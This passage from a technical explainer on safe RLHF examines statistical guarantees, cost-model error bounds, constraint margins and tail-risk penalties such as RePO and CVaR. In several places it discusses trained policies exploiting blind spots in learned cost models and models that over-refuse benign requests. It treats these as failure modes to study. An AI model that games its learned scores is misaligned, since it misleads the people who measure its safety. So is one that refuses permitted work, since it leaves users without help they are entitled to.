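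The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as the safety set contains. Suppose hostile prompts lead to an average cost of $+4$ and all others to $-1$. The overall average is $-0.75$ when 5% of prompts are hostile, but it rises to $+0.25$ when 25% are, even though the policy hasn't changed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention users who rephrase requests to evade detection. Related guarantees have the same restriction. The algorithms in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) extend to situations absent from training, but only if those come from the same distribution as the training situations.

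The theorem's most restrictive premise is its definition of a safe policy as one whose average score *from the learned cost model* is within the limit. Suppose 40% of a policy's responses are harmful with a true cost of $+4$, and the rest are safe with a true cost of $-2$. The true average is $+0.4$, which is over the limit. If the cost model scores every harmful response 3 points too low, at $+1$, the estimated average is $-0.8$.

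| Safety prompts | Typical upper bound on average cost | Result | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.71 | Pass | +0.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.77 | Pass | +0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.80 | Pass | +0.4 |

A million prompts wouldn't make this policy any less likely to pass.

Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its limit of zero on average cost has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out the safe/unsafe terms in *Safe RLHF*'s loss, and comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. A developer could restore some meaning by scoring a set of labelled responses and finding the cost at which harmful ones begin to outnumber safe ones.

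### Results

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a cost limit of zero, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 training examples resampled for each run. None of the 30 policies exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out dataset. With a true failure rate of 9.5%, 30 independent runs would all succeed 5% of the time, so the result only just supports the claimed maximum failure rate of 10%. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the experiment includes no example of the test rejecting a bad policy. The experiment used the same kind of learned score to determine whether a policy had failed, so it couldn't detect harm that such scores underestimate.

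A further experiment varied the limit, using Llama-3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. *Safe RLHF* met limits of 0, $-4$ and $-7$ but missed $-9$ and $-12$, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each limit had only one run. *Safe RLHF* is trained to meet the limit with no margin, so its average cost can easily end up slightly over. A fairer comparison would tighten *Safe RLHF*'s limit by HC-RLHF's training margin.

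The researchers also had a language model compare the two methods' responses. They describe the judge as GPT-4, but as GPT-4o-mini in an appendix. The table gives HC-RLHF's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison with *Safe RLHF* | Llama-3.2-3B, wins | Llama-3.2-3B, losses | Qwen2.5-3B, wins | Qwen2.5-3B, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
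| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 29% | 49% | 33% |
| Overall quality, prompts in eight harm categories | 28% | 17% | 35% | 20% |

The helpfulness result is fairly strong for this sample size. If the two Llama models were equally helpful, a gap at least as large as 55 to 30 would occur about 1% of the time. For harmlessness, the corresponding figure is about 6%. The harmlessness score also partly measures helpfulness, because the judge is told to favour responses that follow the user's instructions and, once a response is safe, to look for more helpful information.

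The pessimistic limit is unlikely to explain the gain in helpfulness. Any policy that meets it also meets the ordinary limit, so it can't raise the best available reward. Yet when the cost model rated both methods' responses safe, HC-RLHF also had the higher learned reward 70% of the time with Llama-3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. The optimiser may be one reason, since HC-RLHF used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, while the original *Safe RLHF* code uses PPO. Another possible reason is that *Safe RLHF* can end up far inside its limit and give up reward unnecessarily, as the re-measured Beaver-v1 did.

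Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often the models refused benign requests. The helpfulness wins make it unlikely that HC-RLHF refused most requests, but they don't rule out more refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Guarantees without the true reward

In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) aim for a guarantee about the true reward instead of a learned one. Their algorithm, POSTPI, doesn't observe rewards and receives only a dataset of human preferences. The user chooses an initial policy and a confidence level, and POSTPI limits the probability of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward. The earlier *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, assumed that the algorithm observes rewards, and limited the probability of returning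 a policy below a minimum performance chosen by the user.

A relative guarantee suits preference data because the undetermined zero point cancels out when two policies are compared. For harm, such a guarantee would mean that the trained policy is probably no more harmful than the reference policy. This would be useful if the reference policy were already acceptably safe, but would offer little assurance if training started from a model as harmful as Alpaca-7B.

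Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, and found that it reliably provided the guarantee. Language models would be harder because their range of possible responses is much larger. Any guarantee based on preferences alone also depends on those preferences reflecting the true reward, so it can't correct a mistake that annotators make consistently.

### Testing against fresh human labels

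A developer could keep HC-RLHF's safety test but replace the cost model's scores with human judgements. UMass Amherst describes a version of the framework in which the user labels each outcome as undesirable or not. The algorithm then limits the probability of returning a solution whose rate of undesirable outcomes exceeds a chosen level. For a language model, annotators would label the trained policy's responses to the safety prompts. The chosen level would then be a rate of harmful responses, which is easier to interpret than an average cost.

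The t-test is unsuitable when harmful responses are rare. If annotators find none, the sample's standard deviation is zero and the t-test gives an upper bound of 0%, however few responses they checked. An exact calculation avoids this error. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of finding no harmful responses among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Showing with 90% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 230 labeled responses, none of them harmful, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,300. A policy with a true rate of 0.2% would pass the 230-label test only 63% of the time, and each failed attempt would require a new set of labels.

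Because labels are so expensive, setting some aside only for testing is a loss. *SNPL* (2025) describes a way to learn a policy and test it on the same data. The method adds noise to the choice of policy, so that the choice depends less on the data, and corrects the confidence bounds for the remaining dependence. It would save fewer labels in RLHF, because a newly trained policy produces new responses that the existing labels don't cover.

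*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses fresh human judgements during training. In one of its algorithms, several evaluators each answer three questions for every prompt: which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a response from the current policy is harmless. With 64 prompts and three evaluators, one training update would need 576 answers, more than twice the 230 labels in the test at the end of training.

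Fresh labels would correct the cost model's errors in predicting annotators' judgements. If scarce training data led the model to rate a harmful answer as safe, for example, annotators could still recognise the harm. But fresh labels would still miss harms that only a careful, well-informed judge would recognise. If annotators miss half of all harmful responses, a certified rate of 1% allows a true rate of 2%. Training can also increase the share they miss, because the cost model learned to overlook the same harms as the annotators and the policy may have exploited this. Using experts with more time, or annotators with better tools, would make the final test more independent of the training labels.

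A model that refuses every request could also pass this test. The Seldonian framework allows several constraints at once, so a developer could add a limit on over-refusal, measured by human labels on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. With a failure probability of 5% for each constraint, the chance of returning a policy that violates either is at most 10%. If no trained policy met both limits, the algorithm would return no solution rather than a policy that was safe only because it refused.

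## Bounds on the cost model's own error, and constraint margins

A cost model's training data give some indication of where its scores are unreliable, without new labels. A score is probably close to the annotators' view if the response resembles many that annotators compared, but could be far off if it resembles few. For simple cost models, statistical theory uses this resemblance to bound the error in each response's score with a stated probability.

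A developer can add each response's error bound to its estimated cost, or use the largest bound as a constraint margin, which tightens the limit on average cost by the same amount whatever responses the policy generates. A margin is simpler but can cause far more refusals for the same reduction in harm.

### An error bound for each response

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses reward models that are linear in known features, and Wachi and colleagues extend the analysis to harm. A vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each response. It has norm at most 1 and could come from the last layer of a frozen language model. The true cost is a weighted sum of these features, $c^* = w^* \cdot \phi$, where the weights $w^*$ are unknown and have norm at most $B$. The cost model is $C = \hat w \cdot \phi$, where $\hat w$ are the weights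 that best fit the annotators' comparisons.

A comparison gives information only about the features in which its two responses differ. The following matrix adds up these differences over the dataset:

$$\Sigma = \nu I + \sum_i \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top, \qquad \Delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i'),$$

where $\nu$ is a small positive constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every response satisfies

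$$|C(x,y) - c^*(x,y)| \le u(x,y) = a\,\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}.$$

The factor $a$ limits how much the fitted and true costs can disagree on the training comparisons as a whole. The square root converts that limit into a limit on the error for one response. The square root is large when the response's features point in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered, because two sets of weights can agree on almost all the training data and still differ widely in that direction.

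Suppose two features describe answers to the cleaning-products question. *Openness* measures how openly a response offers dangerous help, and *detail* measures how much working detail its warnings contain compared with a typical answer. In 10,000 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in openness only, and in 4 comparisons they differ by 1 in detail only. If $\nu$ is negligible, the bound is

$$u = a\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{openness}^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{\text{detail}^2}{4}}.$$

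Let the true weights be 2 for openness and 3.9 for detail. The cost model gets the weight for openness right, but annotators happened to split evenly on the four comparisons about detail, so its weight for detail is 0. The table uses $a = 8$.

| Response | Openness | Detail | Estimated cost | Bound $u$ | Pessimistic cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.08 | −1.92 | −2 |
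| Sound answer | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 | −0.96 | −1 |
| Disguised harmful answer | −0.25 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 3.60 | +3.10 | +3 |
| Safe answer with little detail | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.00 | +1.00 | −2.9 |

The bound is large for the disguised harmful answer, whose cost estimate is unreliable, and adding it puts that answer's pessimistic cost just above its true cost. But the bound gives only the size of the possible error, not its direction, so it also adds 2 to the cost of the last answer, whose true cost is below the cost model's estimate. Another 96 comparisons about detail would cut the harmful answer's bound from 3.60 to 0.72, but any number of further comparisons about openness would barely change it.

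The value $a = 8$ is much smaller than the theory allows. Wachi and colleagues give $a$ as an unspecified constant times

$$\sqrt{\gamma^2\,(d + \ln(1/\delta)) + \nu B^2}, \qquad \gamma = 2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}.$$

With 90% confidence and weights of length 4.4, as in the example, this is about 170. The exponential appears because annotators' choices reveal little about the size of a large gap in cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators agree 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so telling the two apart takes many comparisons.

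Comparing two responses to a prompt never shrinks the bound for features they share, such as the prompt's topic. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring features relative to a reference point, usually the average for an existing policy, but that doesn't work for a cost limit, which depends on the absolute level of the scores. Labels for single responses help because, in the version of the bound that Wachi and colleagues give for such data, $\Sigma$ sums the features themselves instead of their differences, so every labelled response on a topic reduces the uncertainty about that topic.

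In this theory, the "true" cost is whatever score generates the annotators' choices, so the bound, like the spread of an ensemble, doesn't cover harms that annotators consistently miss.

### Bounding an average

A limit on average cost needs a bound only on the policy's average error, which can be much smaller than the average of the separate bounds. Xiong and colleagues describe both options for rewards. For costs, one option adds $u(x,y)$ to the score of each response. The other adds a single penalty for the whole policy, calculated from its average features:

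$$a\,\sqrt{\bar\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bar\phi}, \qquad \bar\phi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(x,y)].$$

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. Both have an openness of $-0.5$, but one has a detail of $+0.5$ and the other $-0.5$. The bound on the cost model's error is 2.0 for each answer but 0.04 for the policy's average. Any mistake in the weight for detail makes one score too high and the other too low by the same amount, so these errors cancel in the average.

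Xiong and colleagues note that the penalty on single responses is easier to use, because a developer can put the adjusted score directly into PPO. They also prove that, in the reward setting, a policy trained with this pessimism falls short of any alternative policy by at most twice the average error bound on the *alternative's* responses. Pessimism therefore loses little when good answers resemble the training data, but the guarantee is weak when they are unusual, which is also when over-refusal is most likely.

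### From score errors to a policy over the limit

Wachi and colleagues use the error bounds to limit how far a trained policy can exceed the cost limit. Their method, SACPO, relies on the exact form of the best policy, in which helpfulness and harm are separate factors:

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda C/\beta}.$$

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, with KL weight $\beta$, and then train the resulting policy for safety, with KL weight $\beta/\lambda$. Each step can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward or cost model. The theory still applies because the trained policy implies a reward and a cost through the same formula.

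Suppose the trained policy $\hat\pi$ meets the limit according to the estimated cost. The theorem then limits its true excess cost to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[u_c\, e^{2\Gamma/\beta}\right], \qquad \Gamma = u_r + \lambda^* u_c + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B.$$

Here $u_r$ and $u_c$ are the error bounds for reward and cost, $\pi^*$ is the policy that would be best if both were known exactly, $\lambda^*$ is its multiplier, and $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier used in training. The table assumes that $\lambda^* = \hat\lambda = 1$ and that every response has the same bounds.

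| Error bounds $u_r = u_c$ | KL weight $\beta$ | Limit on excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 596 |

Dai and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues both used a KL weight of 0.1 in training. At that weight, doubling the error bounds makes the limit more than 100 times as large.

The exponential factor appears because the bound averages $u_c$ over responses from $\pi^*$, and the actual harm need not be that large. The harm comes from $\hat\pi$, whose average underestimation is at most the average of $u_c$ over its own responses. With error bounds of 0.1, the excess is therefore at most 0.1. To express the result in terms of $\pi^*$, the proof multiplies by the ratio $\hat\pi/\pi^*$, which can be as large as $e^{2\Gamma/\beta}$. The bound in terms of $\pi^*$ is useful before training because it shows that small score errors can move the policy a long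 way when the KL weight is low. A developer who already has a trained policy can sample from it and use the direct bound.

Too much caution also weakens the theorem's guarantee, just as too little does, because raising $\hat\lambda$ above $\lambda^*$ increases $\Gamma$. This happens even though a higher multiplier never raises the policy's average estimated cost.

In practice, Wachi and colleagues set the multiplier high on purpose. They argue that adjusting it during training is slow and unstable because evaluations of a language model are so noisy. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains one model for helpfulness only and then retrains it for safety with a conservatively large multiplier $\bar\lambda$. It then averages the weights of the two models, giving the safer model a share $q$. If the averaging applied to log-probabilities instead of network weights, the result would be exactly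 the best policy for a multiplier of $q\bar\lambda$:

$$\pi_0^{\,1-q}\,\pi_{\bar\lambda}^{\,q} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r - q\bar\lambda C)/\beta}.$$

In the experiments, $\bar\lambda$ was 10 and $q$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, giving multipliers of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Averaging network weights only approximates training with these multipliers, but it lets a developer try several levels of caution without more training. In GPT-4 evaluations, P-SACPO balanced helpfulness and safety better than averaging one model trained for helpfulness with another trained for safety.

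The formula implies that the order of the two steps shouldn't matter, but training for safety first sometimes gave noticeably different results, especially with the largest multiplier. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent the best policy or that DPO did not reach it. They chose multipliers by hand and compared win rates, so the experiments don't test the theorem about exceeding the limit.

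### Fixed margins

The simplest way to allow for error is a fixed margin. *Safe RLHF* adds an offset $d$ to the constraint, making it $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the second and third, so the average estimated cost had to be $-3$ or lower in the last two rounds. They also changed the step size and the prompts after the first round, so their results do not isolate the effect of the margin.

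A margin $m$ covers the cost model's error if the model's average underestimation on the final policy's responses is at most $m$. The developer usually doesn't know this average, and it can change as the policy trains. HC-RLHF's training margin depends on how much the estimated costs vary, not on how wrong they are.

Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average cost. Suppose harmful responses have a cost of $+4$. If safe responses have a cost of $-4$, a limit of $-3$ on the average allows 12.5% of responses to be harmful. If safe responses have a cost of $-10$, the same limit allows 50%.

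### Margins compared with bounds on each response

The policy's exact form shows what a uniform margin can and can't do. With a margin $m$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + m\big).$$

The term $\lambda m$ is the same for every policy, so for any $\lambda$ the best policy is still proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda C)/\beta}$. The margin only changes the $\lambda$ at which training settles.

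A bound for each response changes the policy itself. With $C + u$ in place of $C$, the log-odds between two responses to the same prompt become

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r_1 - r_2 - \lambda(C_1 - C_2) - \lambda(u_1 - u_2)}{\beta}.$$

The last term, $\lambda(u_1 - u_2)$, does not appear with a uniform margin. It makes the less certain response less likely, in addition to the effect of any difference in estimated cost. If all responses to a prompt have the same bound, the term is zero and the bound acts like a margin.

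In the cleaning-products example, with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 as before, no multiplier $\lambda$ makes the sound answer score highest on estimated costs alone, so no margin can either. With the bounds from the two-feature example instead, the sound answer scores highest for any $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 2.1.

The KL penalty makes the policy a mixture. The table uses $\beta = 0.25$ and the same reference policy as before, which gives the harmful answer 1% of the time. Both cautious policies have limits tight enough to cut harmful answers to 5%.

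| Method | Multiplier | Refusals | Sound answers | Harmful answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 0 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 4.0 |
| Uniform margin of 1.8 | 2.5 | 83% | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Bound on each response | 0.43 | 0.2% | 95% | 5% | 2.1 |

The margin prevents as much harm as the response bounds, but only by refusing 83% of the time. To make the harmful answer less likely, it has to raise the penalty on estimated cost. The sound answer has nearly the same estimated cost, so it is penalized almost as much.

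The comparison favours response bounds because the sound answer's bound is so small. The safe answer with little detail has a bound of 2, so its pessimistic cost is $+1$. Suppose that answer also has a reward of 2 and the reference policy gives it as often as a refusal. At $\lambda = 1$, the policy would choose a refusal over that answer about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% for the ordinary sound answer. Response bounds therefore concentrate over-refusal on requests whose good answers are unusual, while a margin spreads it according to estimated cost. A test set with only familiar topics would overstate how well response bounds work.

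### Tightening the limit by the error radius

A margin can still provide a guarantee about true cost if it is at least as large as the cost model's error. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive such a margin from the preference data. They state their results for a minimum average score. In terms of cost, their *error radius* $\varepsilon_c$ is an upper bound on the error for every response at once:

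$$\varepsilon_c = \min\Big\{2B,\; \max_{x,y} u(x,y)\Big\}.$$

The cap of $2B$ holds automatically, because true and estimated costs both lie between $-B$ and $B$.

The conservative version of their method requires an average estimated cost of at most $-\varepsilon_c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error bounds hold for all responses. The true average cost then exceeds the estimated average by at most $\varepsilon_c$, so it is at most zero. Unlike the guarantee for HC-RLHF, which concerns the cost model's output, this one concerns the cost that generated the annotators' choices.

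The method finds the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval:

1. If the policy with $\lambda = 0$ already meets the tightened limit, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for any policy strictly inside the tightened limit. The best candidate gives the response with the lowest estimated cost to every prompt.
3. If even that policy fails, stop and return nothing.
4. If it passes, use it to calculate a multiplier that is certainly large enough, and search between zero and that value. At each step, test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the crossing point.
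5. Return the policy at the upper end of the final interval, which always meets the tightened limit.

Latham and Moharrami also limit how much helpfulness this caution loses. Measuring helpfulness as average reward minus the KL penalty, the returned policy falls short of the best policy that truly meets the original limit by at most

$$\min\Big\{2\varepsilon_r,\; \frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big\} + 2\lambda\varepsilon_c + \lambda h.$$

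Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the error radius of the reward model, $\lambda$ is the returned multiplier, and $h$ is how far the returned policy is inside the tightened limit. Suppose $\varepsilon_r = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_c = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $h = 0.02$.

| Source of loss | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reward model | $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.1)$ | 0.20 |
| Errors in the cost model, and the margin for them | $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.3$ | 0.90 |
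| Search ended before reaching the limit exactly | $1.5 \times 0.02$ | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.13 |

The multiplier converts harm into units of reward, which explains the middle row. The best policy may have a true average cost of zero but an estimated cost of $+0.3$, because the cost model can also overestimate. The tightened limit is $-0.3$, so the method may have to lower estimated cost by 0.6 compared with the best policy, losing 1.5 units of reward per unit of cost. Without the margin, the middle row would be half as large, but the true average cost could exceed the limit by up to 0.3.

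As data accumulate, errors in the cost model matter more relative to errors in the reward model. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve both radii. In the example, the loss from reward errors would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, while the loss from cost errors would fall only from 0.90 to 0.45.

The method can return no policy even when a good one exists. In the two-feature example, a response that varies only in detail could have a bound as large as 4, so the tightened limit would be $-4$. Refusing every time has an estimated cost of $-2$, which exceeds that limit, so the method returns nothing. A policy that always gives the sound answer has a true cost of $-1$, which is within the original limit. The radius is large because it covers every possible response, including ones that this policy never gives.

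Latham and Moharrami also give a sharper bound for a single policy, based on its average features. For the policy that always gives the sound answer, this bound is 0.04, which certifies a true average cost of at most $-0.96$. The sharper bound holds even for policies trained on the same data, so a developer could train a policy with response bounds and then use the sharper bound to certify the policy's average cost.

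### Assumptions and the size of the constant

The guarantee assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features. Latham and Moharrami warn that it doesn't automatically apply when a developer trains the whole network, as is usual for cost models. If the features can't express the true cost, some error remains however many comparisons annotators make. The method also needs exact averages over all possible responses, which is feasible when the policy chooses from a short list but not when it generates free-form text.

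Even when the assumptions hold, the basic bound is far too large for the experiment that Latham and Moharrami ran. They used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and described each response with 768 features from a sentence-embedding model. The larger of their two fitted weight vectors had a length of about 116. Their bound grows with

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_B} = 2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B},$$

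where the exponent is $2B$ because two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by 2. For $B = 116$, this is about $6 \times 10^{100}$. Dividing by the square root of the number of comparisons barely helps. At 90% confidence, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is still more than $10^{99}$.

The cap reduces the radius to 232, which is the full width of the assumed score range, $-116$ to $116$, so the bound adds no information. With that margin, the conservative method would require an average score above 231. No policy could reach that, so the method would have stopped without returning one.

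An appendix gives a refined bound whose leading term grows with $1/\sqrt{\gamma_B}$ instead of $1/\gamma_B$, but for this dataset that term is still about $10^{53}$. The bound also has a remainder proportional to $1/\gamma_B$, which exceeds $10^{103}$ if the comparisons span all 768 features. In that case, the refined formula uses a simpler alternative of about $10^{100}$. Under Latham and Moharrami's condition, the refinement becomes useful only with far more than $10^{106}$ comparisons.

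These figures assume that two responses to a prompt could differ in score by as much as 232. Real gaps are probably much smaller, since the embeddings of two answers to the same question tend to be similar. If a sharper analysis could assume a maximum gap of 5, $1/\gamma_B$ would be about 150. The simplest form of the bound would still be at least about 210, because with 768 features some directions have little data. That is far larger than the 0.24 by which the policy in the experiment had to improve its average score.

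The experiment doesn't test the guarantee. Latham and Moharrami maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, the reverse of *Safe RLHF*. The policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt and had to close 70% of the gap in estimated helpfulness between the reference policy and the most helpful choices. It missed this target by only 0.0006 in training and met it on test data, and its estimated safety score also rose. But the researchers used the same learned scores to define the goal, train the policy and measure the result, and they did not run the conservative variant.

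They also ran simulations with known true scores, using 100 prompts with 10 responses each. As the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, both the constraint violation and the loss in reward fell towards zero. These runs used the version without a margin, and the linear model was correct by construction. The results support the claim that errors from scarce data shrink as data is added, but not that a margin of practical size would cover the errors of a neural cost model.

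For now, the bounds are useful only for their relative size, which indicates which responses differ most from the training data. A developer can keep the square root and choose the factor $a$ by experiment, or use the spread of an ensemble instead. Both options give up the guarantee. The factor $a$, or $k$ for an ensemble, then sets the balance between unsafe compliance and over-refusal.

### Pessimism in safe reinforcement learning

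Adding an error bound to cost is an older idea from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must stay within a cost budget while it explores an unfamiliar environment. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a line of algorithms that combine *optimistic* rewards with *pessimistic* costs. When the agent has rarely tried an action, it raises the action's estimated reward to encourage exploration, and raises its estimated cost to limit exploration to what is probably safe. Both additions shrink as the agent gains experience. With high probability, their algorithm keeps expected cost within the budget throughout learning. It needs a known safe policy to start from, and its guarantee on lost reward weakens as that policy's expected cost gets closer to the budget.

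Optimism about reward makes sense only if trying an action reveals its true reward and cost. Xiong and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF by collecting new human labels and using a second policy to seek out responses on which the reward model is uncertain. In ordinary constrained RLHF the reward and cost models are fixed, so trying an overrated answer doesn't correct its score, and an optimistic bonus would make exploitation worse. This setting is closer to *offline* safe reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate actions that are unsafe or unlike the dataset, then train the agent to underestimate their rewards and overestimate their costs. Their method performed particularly well on safety in simulated control tasks. In a language model, the same approach would penalise a sound but unfamiliar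 answer twice, once for uncertain helpfulness and once for uncertain harm, while a familiar refusal would avoid both penalties.

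## Constraints on the worst responses

Even with good error bounds, a limit on average cost allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Limits on the worst responses prevent it, but only for harmful responses that the cost model scores highly.

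### How an average hides harm

Suppose a policy answers ten prompts and the cost model gives the responses these costs, in order:

$$-6,\; -5,\; -5,\; -4,\; -4,\; -3,\; -3,\; -2,\; +3,\; +8$$

The average harm cost is $-2.1$, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though two of the ten responses are harmful. A stricter limit might not help, because the policy could meet it by making the safe responses safer.

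Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, saw this pattern when they trained a model to rank search passages. Tightening the average limit and raising a fixed penalty both left a long tail of large violations. Peng and colleagues found something similar in constrained RLHF. They used *Safe RLHF* to train Alpaca-7B on prompts where its average cost was already below the limit but nearly half its responses were unsafe, and the model did not become any safer.

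### Penalising each violation

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. With $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C^+].$$

In the example, only the costs of $+3$ and $+8$ contribute to $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$, which is 1.1. This expectation is zero only when no response has a positive cost. Peng and colleagues prove that, if $\lambda$ can grow without limit, this problem is equivalent to requiring $C \le 0$ for every response. Dai and colleagues had relaxed that strict requirement to a limit on the average cost.

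*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging, so its penalty for the ten responses would be zero. The paper rejects limits on single responses because they would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". RePO partly avoids this problem because it averages all the violations instead of penalising only the largest.

In each batch, RePO trains responses with costs of zero or below on reward alone, and the others on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with the result divided by $1+\lambda$. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises by a step size times the average of $C^+$. With a step size of 0.1, the ten responses would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.11, whereas the opening-round settings of *Safe RLHF* would lower it to 0.98. RePO's $\lambda$ never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

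The table shows the share of responses judged safe. In the first row, the judge is the cost model that supplied the training signal. In the other rows, the judge is GPT-4o, first on 100 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and then on those plus about 400 from four other sets.

| Judge | Alpaca-7B, *Safe RLHF* | Alpaca-7B, RePO | Llama-3.2-3B, *Safe RLHF* | Llama-3.2-3B, RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost model | 90.58% | 96.08% | 76.74% | 91.46% |
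| GPT-4o, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | 81% | 94% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, all prompts | 51.16% | 72.03% | 45.91% | 68.60% |

GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, confirmed the improvement but found much more remaining harm on unfamiliar prompts. On questions about physical safety, such as whether holding soda in the mouth for an hour removes plaque, it rated only 49% of RePO's responses safe. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on the four other sets because they doubted its accuracy there.

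The RePO paper treats its comparison with *Safe RLHF* as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but the models also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, the *Safe RLHF* model was the released Beaver-v1. For Llama-3.2-3B, both models were trained for the paper, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high.

RePO also had the higher learned reward with both starting models. One likely reason is that RePO doesn't favour safer responses once the cost is below zero. In the cleaning-products example, the sound answer has a cost of $-1$ and the refusal has a cost of $-2$. RePO penalises neither, so the sound answer scores higher however large $\lambda$ becomes. This could reduce over-refusal, but Peng and colleagues didn't count refusals of benign requests.

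Hounie and colleagues go further and give every training example its own multiplier. Their safety constraints require a high probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a low one for each safe prompt, without using a cost model. A variant loosens the constraint for examples where it conflicts too much with the main objective. The constraint loss averaged 0.09 over the worst 5% of test examples, compared with 0.31 under a limit on the average. The model refused all the unsafe test prompts while losing 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions. Models trained with limits on the average lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate. The method relies on correct prompt labels, since a harmful prompt labelled safe would teach the model not to refuse.

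### Measuring the tail

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that all but a chosen share of responses stay at or below. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst share. For the ten responses:

| Worst share | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 | +8 |
| 20% | −2 | +5.5 |
| 50% | −4 | +0.6 |

With a worst share of 20%, VaR meets a limit of zero and would still meet it if the last two responses were far more harmful. CVaR accounts for how harmful they are. With a worst share of 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

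CVaR for a worst share $p$ can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \tfrac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ shows that CVaR is at most RePO's average violation divided by $p$. For the ten responses, this bound is 11 for the worst 10% and 5.5 for the worst 20%. Reducing RePO's penalty therefore lowers the bound for every $p$.

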